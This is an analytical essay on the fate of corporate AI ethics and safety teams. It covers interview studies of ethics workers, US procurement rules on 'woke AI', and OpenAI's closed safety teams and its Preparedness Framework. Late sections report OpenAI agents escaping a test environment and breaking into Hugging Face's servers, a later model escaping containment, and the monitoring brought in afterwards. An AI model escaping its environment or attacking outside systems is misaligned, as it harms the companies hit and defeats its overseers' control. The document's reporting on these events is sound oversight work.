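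The record partly supports this argument. According to former employees, Microsoft launched its image generator without either of the remedies its ethics team had proposed. Karen Hao found that Facebook's Responsible AI team had concentrated on bias while the company weakened projects against misinformation. But a team that is useful for publicity can also find real faults. Facebook Dating left out a race filter on an ethics team's advice, and Twitter's team published embarrassing results about an algorithm that the company then dropped.

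The charge that ethics teams were decorative also fits badly with Andreessen's charge that they slowed products down, since a team needs some power over a product to delay it. The two criticisms can hardly both be true of the same team, but they could be true of different ones, which is a reason to judge each team by what it changed.

Josh Simons, who used to research AI ethics at Facebook, deplored the 2023 cuts to ethics teams because he thought the teams were among the few groups inside large technology companies that made engineers think about the people their systems affected. But he also argued that unelected engineers should not decide how society is shaped. For example, an ethics team might decide which content moderation mistakes matter most, even though most of the people affected have never heard of the team and cannot vote it out.

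Andreessen also attacks "unelected, and unaccountable" experts, but he wants to leave more decisions to markets, while Simons wants more democratic control. Simons's objection supports published rules and laws that let outsiders challenge a company's choices. It doesn't support the cuts, because it applies at least as strongly to the product managers and chief executives who make the same decisions after an ethics team has gone.

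### The quarrel over catastrophe

Ethics researchers also argued in 2023 with people who feared AI more than they did. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the open letter that Musk signed in March, which called for a pause. They said it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. Asked about Gebru's concerns, Hinton said they were less "existentially serious" than his own.

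The disagreement was partly about how likely AI is to kill everybody. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent will put that danger first, while someone who puts it close to zero will see talk of extinction as free advertising for companies that want their products to sound powerful. The two sides also disagreed about whether their causes compete. They do compete for researchers, money and politicians' time, but both sides wanted companies to test their systems, disclose more and delay a launch when necessary.

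Andreessen put "existential risk" and "tech ethics" on the same list of enemies, so the quarrel between the two fields made no difference to him. The quarrel probably didn't make ethics teams much easier to cut either, because most of the closures came before it peaked. The two fields have since moved closer together. Google's AI responsibility team, for example, studies both weapons risks and chatbots' effects on users.

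### The order on "woke AI"

Two years after the cuts, the critics' case became government policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on AI purchasing published in the Federal Register. It tells agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order applies to government purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to other customers.

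The second principle bars developers from deliberately building political judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also tells officials to let companies comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. So a company can apparently keep a contested rule if it publishes it. This is the most defensible part of the order, and it partly meets Simons's objection.

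The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend. It includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which everyone should want to prevent. But it also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly claims about facts. If an official asks a chatbot whether employers treat identical job applications differently according to the applicant's apparent race, a truthful answer has to mention the many experiments in which they did. A company afraid of losing a contract might train its model to avoid the subject. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

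*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memo repeats the principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, a vendor must supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way for them to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including pairs of matched political questions, but the memo sets no pass mark. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

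Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair, since large developers publish most of the required documents anyway. A stricter memo would have needed an official definition of political neutrality, and the research gives little reason to think the government could write a good one.

### What agencies put in their contracts

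Contract clauses based on the memo vary widely. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains one of the more demanding clauses. By default, a contractor's system must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, or the department can withhold payment. The clause does not apply to the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories.

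The same clause requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Ethics teams do the same fairness testing when they check for demographic bias, so an order against "woke AI" has led at least one department to demand work that some critics of these teams wanted companies to stop doing. In its letter, the department also calls responsible AI "a paramount concern" in federal purchasing.

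Companies could not be sure every agency would agree. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a clause that named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests. The GSA also planned to use its own undisclosed tests. A revised draft, quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), still barred contractors from deliberately embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

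*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that had major problems with the draft clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". These companies had commercial reasons to dislike a vague rule that could lose them a contract, and they are not known for defending progressive causes against Trump.

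The GSA largely gave way. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version drops the ban on ideological judgements and hardly mentions the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively, and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as 19 October 2026 and says that formal rulemaking will follow.

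The Pentagon took a different approach in a memo of 20 October, the day after the GSA's clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo gives purchasing staff templates for applying both principles. Compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory under the memo, but staff may adapt the wording to each contract. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to meet different standards of neutrality.

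Testing will be the hardest part to do fairly. Chatterjee's results suggest that a model could pass or fail depending on how an official words the instructions. Barmettler's results suggest that a model could look left-wing on a questionnaire but centrist on actual policies. If the tests are secret, a company that fails one cannot find out whether the problem is in its model or in the test. Developers will need staff who understand these measurements, and some of the best-qualified people used to work on ethics teams.

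In a separate dispute in early 2026, Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. A developer that loses a contract over its model's politics would probably have a weaker case than Anthropic, unless it could show that officials were punishing it for its own views.

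## What interviews with ethics workers show about their power

Around the time of the cuts, two groups of researchers asked ethics staff how much power they had. The answers fell somewhere between Andreessen's description of them as obstructive and the charge of ethics washing. Ethics workers could usually measure a problem and report it, but they could rarely make a product team fix it unless the fix also helped the company.

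### Policies that stop short of the product

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at large technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without specialising in responsible AI, and could describe how colleagues saw ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They did not observe anyone working inside a company, so they could not check what the interviewees told them.

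The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many declined because they had signed confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers had advised against taking part, and others worried about privacy or gave no reason. The refusals could have skewed the results in either direction. People who feared their employers may have stayed silent, which would make the work look safer than it was. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

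The main finding was decoupling, a gap between a company's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results. Suppose a company promises that its products will treat different groups fairly. If nobody tests the products, its practice does not match its policy. If an ethics team tests every product but managers release the unfair ones anyway, the practice matches the policy but makes no difference to users. Outsiders will find this second gap harder to spot, because the company can truthfully say that it employs ethicists and runs tests. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to the second gap because its results are so hard to measure.

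One interviewee, a director the researchers call Siva, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticised the same company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Managers who don't know that a team exists can't ask it for advice, though this sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

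Product teams were mostly friendly when ethics staff approached them, but the staff couldn't order changes, so they relied on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning employees who try to establish new ways of working without the power to require them. One of them, Dave, found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered instead to help them "make a better product". Some products did change, so this isn't quite ethics washing, but whether a product changed depended heavily on who happened to be working on it.

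### Launches, measurements and reorganisations

Launches came before almost everything else. Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed, and senior managers set deadlines with investors in mind. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, recalled product teams replying that "we have to get to launch", but without hostility. Many teams consulted ethics staff after they had trained a model and shortly before they released it. Replacing bad training data at that stage could mean starting again, whereas acting on a warning during the design might have taken an afternoon. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

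Ethics work was also hard to measure. Many technology firms set a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by how much they contribute to it. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to assess the merits of adding "friction", or features that slow people down, to make its AI products more responsible. To persuade the company, he had to show that it would lose more money without the friction than with it. He never saw evidence strong enough to do that.

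Suppose, using invented figures, that friction costs a company $2 million a year in lost advertising revenue, which it can measure with a short experiment. Without friction, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of a scandal that costs $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the friction is worth having. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is only $1.5 million, and the friction costs more than it saves. A few years' experience at one company isn't enough to distinguish those two probabilities, so a manager who wants to avoid the certain cost will usually win the argument. The calculation also leaves out any harm to users that doesn't cost the company money.

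Fairness tests raised a similar problem. Engineers asked whether they had to score 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no agreed answer. Some companies have since counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets, according to recent studies cited by Deng and colleagues, but a team can complete all its documents and still release a harmful product.

Reorganisations then destroyed many of the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade people. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. He thought managers treated the company's structure like its website, making small changes and keeping those that improved the figures. Frequent reorganisation probably harms ethics staff more than other staff. A new product manager gets authority over the product with the job, but an ethicist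 whose contacts have moved has to start persuading people again.

### Who takes the risk

If a company has no procedure for delaying a launch, an individual employee has to object. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to find a serious fault just before a launch one day and "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with nothing to protect him. He added that the people who had to deliver such news were often too junior to make the decision. Objecting could also hurt their careers, because companies tended to promote people for launching products and improving the main metrics.

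Ali and colleagues argue that this risk is greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most invested in the work tended to come from such backgrounds and had often experienced discrimination. She felt she had to speak up about wrongs elsewhere in the company as well as in her own team. When engineers responded aggressively, she had to be "diplomatic and graceful about it". Many interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of what could happen.

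This is a convincing account of how the risk could become unequal, since people who object more often have more chances to annoy their managers. It doesn't measure the inequality. Dave, who is white, felt the pressure too, and 25 interviews are too few to compare how often people from different groups lose promotions or jobs. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also describes an unequal burden, along with a weariness that several of its interviewees felt. One was tired of "bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines". (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are performance targets.)

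A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment early in a product's development and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They generally liked this system. It should also reduce the personal risk, because an employee who follows a required procedure is less exposed than one who volunteers an objection. But it did not necessarily give ethics staff the power to change the product.

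### "Minimum viable ethics"

*Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people, half of them at social media companies and half at firms that sell to other businesses. The interviewees had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Unlike measuring a fault, fixing it may stop someone else from meeting a target. One interviewee said that even after a fairness measure became part of a company's testing platform, getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

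Formal rules gave ethics workers only limited influence. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled the instructions for one important launch: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The same scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team, which made the final decision, refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it later accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system.

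The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" to mean a narrow kind of ethics work that succeeds when it matches a reason the company already has to act. The two most dependable reasons are the law and product quality.

The law was the stronger of the two. Some interviewees' companies had whole teams for regulatory work such as making the delivery of advertisements fairer. If a tester finds that the software shows an advertisement for a well-paid job mostly to men, the tester can warn the product manager that the company might face an expensive discrimination case. A company lawyer can then insist on a change, whether or not the product manager agrees that the result was unfair. One interviewee said that a lawyer's ruling "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement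 and disagreement".

Arguing that ethics work improves product quality takes more cooperation. A manager on one ethics team described a hypothetical social media platform where racial bias affected creators' earnings. The manager called this a "big trustbuster for the customer experience" that would threaten the platform's growth. An ethicist could make that case to someone who cares only about profit, because creators who feel cheated may take their audiences elsewhere. The case is weaker if the affected group is small or has no other platform to use.

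Neither argument worked for another interviewee, an engineer who wanted a platform to promote better local content so that people would take more part in civic life. The product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not "move their top line goals". No law required the project, and it would have added little to the total time people spent on the platform. If local civic posts took up a thousandth of that time, for example, doubling the time spent on them would raise the total by only 0.1 per cent. Most of the benefit would go to the towns concerned, and the company could not charge them for it.

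The same engineer found product teams more helpful during elections and public unrest, when bad publicity was a greater risk to the company. The engineer developed a tool for those periods to distinguish between types of sensitive content, and it led to a broader project. A crisis can therefore give ethics staff unusual power for a while, and some of what they build during it may last.

Relying on business reasons also changes the work. After one team shifted to legal compliance, a member felt that the team was serving the company rather than "the people who are actually going to be using these products". Another interviewee objected to blocking or altering a model's output whenever certain identity terms appeared. Doing so reduces the company's immediate risk but can erase whole groups of people from the model's answers.

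Several interviewees didn't want more authority. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the final decision, because managers also had to consider the product's usefulness and cost. An ethics team with a veto could easily give too little weight to a product's benefits, but a product manager whose promotion depends on the launch isn't neutral either.

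### What has changed since the layoffs

Neither set of findings greatly surprised people in the field. In 2019 Metcalf, Moss and boyd had argued that companies' faith in technical solutions, merit and markets worked against their ethics staff. In 2021 Rakova and colleagues identified unaccountable decision-making and haphazard priorities as major obstacles.

Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. The count doesn't measure how many companies do this. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still reported far fewer staff for responsible AI than for developing models, and many studies link the shortage to burnout. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Awareness of AI ethics seems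 to have grown faster than the power of the people who work on it.

No study seems to have followed laid-off AI ethics staff into their next jobs. Several people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs before or after the interview, and one said that the work "really can be wiped out overnight". Another was doing, as a volunteer, some of the work of a senior colleague who had been laid off. Research on laid-off technology workers in general, described by the University of Washington (2025), found that many felt alienated when companies announced billion-dollar investments in AI while cutting jobs. People who had worked to prevent harm may have a further reason for distress, because a commentary published by Tech Policy Press suggests that they often expect their work to be weakened or abandoned after they leave.

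More is known about trust and safety staff, whose jobs overlap with those of ethics teams. Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 of them for *The End of Trust and Safety?*. Jackson (2025) quotes the study at length in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*. One interviewee called the work "a profit enabler". Another pointed out that Coca-Cola would not want its advertisements next to a white supremacist post. This is the argument from product quality again, and Jackson doubts it still persuades executives. After Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, its shares reached a record high.

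Meta's share price is a poor test of whether safety staff make a platform more profitable, since investors were also excited about the company's plans for AI, as Jackson acknowledges. If safety staff do increase profits, the loss from cutting them could take years to appear. But executives decide on layoffs based on what they believe now. Once they have seen a competitor cut its safety staff and recover, they can more easily ignore an employee who predicts that advertisers will leave.

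Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Many said that colleagues saw them as a cost, or as people who blocked new products. They felt responsible for users' safety but had limited freedom to act. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, found that trust and safety staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do the job properly. If a large, long-established trust and safety department has these problems, a new ethics team of 20 is unlikely to avoid them.

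Trust and safety may also be narrowing as Ahlawat and colleagues described. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) describes a shift from protecting human rights to a more pragmatic concern with compliance. Platformer had asked why apparently no leader in the field had resigned in protest at recent policy changes and spoken about it publicly. Some may have agreed with the changes. Others had good reason to be careful because, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), continual layoffs had made careers in the field more precarious. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, lists confidentiality agreements and sudden layoffs among the reasons researchers rarely study these workers directly.

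### The missing side of the story

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who did ethics work and agreed to talk about it. Siva is one of the few managers in either of the two main studies who gives the other side's view. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed product managers, but only ones who worked on ethics, and did not seek out company lawyers. A product manager who did not work on ethics might say that ethics staff raised vague concerns at the last minute or took no interest in the product's benefits. The interviewees could not always have answered such complaints, because many admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

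People's accounts of their own motives may also be unreliable. Most of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said they wanted to protect users, but Denyer Willis concluded from 64 interviews in an earlier study that trust and safety staff were mainly concerned with protecting their companies. Both could be right, since removing a fraudster helps users and the company. When the two interests conflict, though, few people would tell an interviewer that they had chosen the company. Shulruff and Menking's sample also favours people who found the job bearable, as all but two still worked in trust and safety or a closely related part of the technology industry.

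No interview study measures how much harm an ethics team prevents. If a tester finds a dangerous fault and engineers repair it before launch, users never learn about it and there is no harm to count. Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review used a controlled experiment.

A company could measure its ethics team's power more easily than the harm the team prevents. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often a product update exceeds a limit on bias but is approved anyway. If managers at one company approved 90 of 100 updates that exceeded the limit, and managers at another approved 10 of 100, ethics staff at the second would probably have much more influence, even if both teams were the same size and followed the same written policy. The figures would need checking, because a company could improve its record by setting a looser limit.

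### Which teams are easiest to cut

The interviews suggest that in a downturn, a company will first cut an ethics team whose work no law requires and whose results do not appear in its main metrics. The team is in more danger if it owns no product and depends on one or two sympathetic executives, who may leave. General advisers and people who study long-term harms fit this description best. Staff who document models for a regulator should be safer.

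Several of the 2022 and 2023 cases fit the prediction. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team but kept the Office of Responsible AI, as Platformer reported. Meta broke up Responsible Innovation, its team of generalists, more than a year before it dispersed Responsible AI, whose work had shifted towards legal compliance. Twitter fits less well, because Chowdhury's team produced unusually precise measurements and the owner, who may never have looked at them, cut the team anyway. These cases are not an independent test of the prediction, because Ahlawat and colleagues were interviewing people while some of the cuts were happening.

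A better test would be to classify existing teams now and see which ones survive the next round of layoffs. Compliance staff might turn out to be less secure than the interviews suggest, because the law can require a company to do certain work without always requiring that people do it, as Meta's automated risk reviews show.

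## OpenAI: whether safety teams have lasted longer than ethics teams

OpenAI closed three of its safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. These teams should have been harder to cut than the ethics teams at Meta or Twitter, because they studied dangers that OpenAI's executives had called potentially fatal to humanity, and the company had publicly promised one team a large amount of computing power. OpenAI's written safety policy has lasted better than the teams, and in August 2026 it delayed work on an unreleased model.

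### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had no solution for "preventing it from going rogue". It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had obtained by then to the problem over the next four years.

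OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised and turned down requests for more, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, put the team's actual share of computing power at 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was loosely worded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. The team might have expected the use of 20 units for four years, or only 20 units' worth of work in total, which is 5 a year. If the company's capacity doubled in the first year, those amounts would be 10 and 2.5 per cent of the new total, respectively. A share of 1 or 2 per cent falls short either way, though not by much on the less generous reading. OpenAI could also have pointed out that it had more than three years left to deliver the rest,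 but the team had already ceased to exist.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving their team and folding it into the company's wider research, ten months after announcing the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He soon joined Anthropic, a rival. Safety researchers could often find similar work at a competitor, so they could resign in protest more easily than most ethics staff.

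### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, six months before the team closed, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The non-profit board controlled the company and did not need investors' approval to dismiss him. Sutskever was one of the directors who made the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman was back within five days.

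Unlike Twitter, where a new owner had replaced the chief executive, OpenAI kept the same chief executive, but the people who could remove him changed. Three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as a person) lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that this "sort of sealed the deal" and that people concerned with AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". The number of such people at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

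The crisis probably hurt the Superalignment team. Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman's return, as Goldman noted, so the team had lost its most senior advocate when it asked for computing power. Dated records of the requests would show how much this mattered. If OpenAI was already refusing such requests in the autumn of 2023, the crisis can't be the main explanation.

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning because, as Tech Brew points out, the inquiry did not produce a written report.

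In remarks published two years after the Superalignment team closed, Altman told the New Yorker he was out of sympathy with much "traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew. He said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Musk is not known to have commented as directly on the work of Twitter's ethics team. Altman's comment reads more like impatience with a school of thought than a wish to stop safety work, though critics of the company may hear it as contempt.

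### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure along with his own resignation, and said that its staff were being "distributed among other teams". He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about their views, they closed the team while accepting that the problem it worked on was unsolved. They may have thought that others could do the work, or that the team made little sense without him.

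Fortune reported at the same time that staff had only nine days to test the safety of the GPT-4o model before its launch that May. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had described the same pressure at other companies.

Mission Alignment was smaller still. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI closed the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the reassignments. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that July, saying there was no single reason for his departure.

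Ropek quotes a company description of the team's work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more technical than Platformer's version. On either description, the team had seven people, no product and a very broad purpose, which put it in much the same position as Meta's Responsible Innovation team. Going by the interviews with ethics workers, such a group would be easy to close, whether it worked on fairness or the future of humanity.

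### OpenAI's only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025, after six years at Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. She worked on how to develop models ethically, how people interact with AI, and whether machines might be conscious. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with her role, who said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement.

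An OpenAI spokesperson said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams already built it into their models. Twitch had given much the same explanation in 2023. Bakalar herself had told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that there should never be just "one person who serves as the moral centre of an AI developer". That is a reason to have more people like her, or at least to teach engineers to do some of the job, but hardly a reason to have none.

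She declined to comment on her departure, and there is no evidence that OpenAI forced her out. It's also unclear who took over her work on machine consciousness, which an engineer is unlikely to take on alongside other duties. According to the same article, other AI developers were hiring more ethicists and philosophers, so the industry as a whole had not lost interest in the subject.

### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

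OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to find out before a model's release whether it could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The team's leadership changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research post, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role within a year and became an intern at the company to write code again.

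A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when OpenAI put safety and research under a new vice-president and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI's reason was that safety work needed a more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches, according to *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026). Google did the reverse in September, moving its responsibility team out of DeepMind. One executive in charge of both safety and research can quickly move researchers onto a safety problem, but also has to decide what happens when a safety test threatens a research deadline.

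In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had taken over its work on risks such as biological and cyber threats. OpenAI called this part of "streamlining" ahead of a public share offering, and Altman had been telling employees to cut back on "side quests". Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

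OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. It said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. As Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that specialists in different areas now have separate responsibilities, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

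Whether somebody still considers the risks together matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. A model might be fairly good at both breaking into computer networks and biology. The cyber specialists might reasonably judge that it could get into a badly defended laboratory but not a bank. The biologists might judge that it could do little harm without unpublished data. Only someone who reads both assessments will notice that the laboratory may hold that data. Jain can do this if she has the time and staff, but she also runs the rest of safety.

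### What the written policy stopped

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, so the board crisis did not end the company's interest in written safety rules. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company needs adequate safeguards even while developing it. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

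On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

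OpenAI's engineers had to stop because nobody could show that the model was safe enough. The ethics workers in the interview studies, by contrast, often had to show that a harm would cost their company money before a product team would change anything. Whatever had happened to the Preparedness team at the end of July, somebody evaluated Astra and applied the team's framework only a week later.

A larger slowdown followed, which news reports tend to confuse with the first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its agents had escaped from a test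 environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so the framework explains the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the general pause.

The company also introduced automated monitoring of a model's internal activity and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. No ethics team in the earlier cases is known to have had a rule under which doubt alone was enough to stop work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. This happens to be the percentage it had promised the Superalignment team, although the two figures measure different things. The computing power for monitoring comes with each job,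 whereas the Superalignment researchers had to ask for every allocation.

There are reasons for caution. The framework was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some people suspected the pause was marketing or a convenient excuse for training that had gone badly. Outsiders had no way of checking. Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

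Still, a publicity stunt would have been expensive at the time of the August pause. Liu reports that OpenAI's operating loss rose to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, and that some investors were disappointed that it lagged so far behind Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories might need to slow development as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped from a restricted environment on 20 September (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). On balance the August pause looks genuine, although OpenAI had just hacked another company and so had reasons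 to slow down regardless of its policies.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

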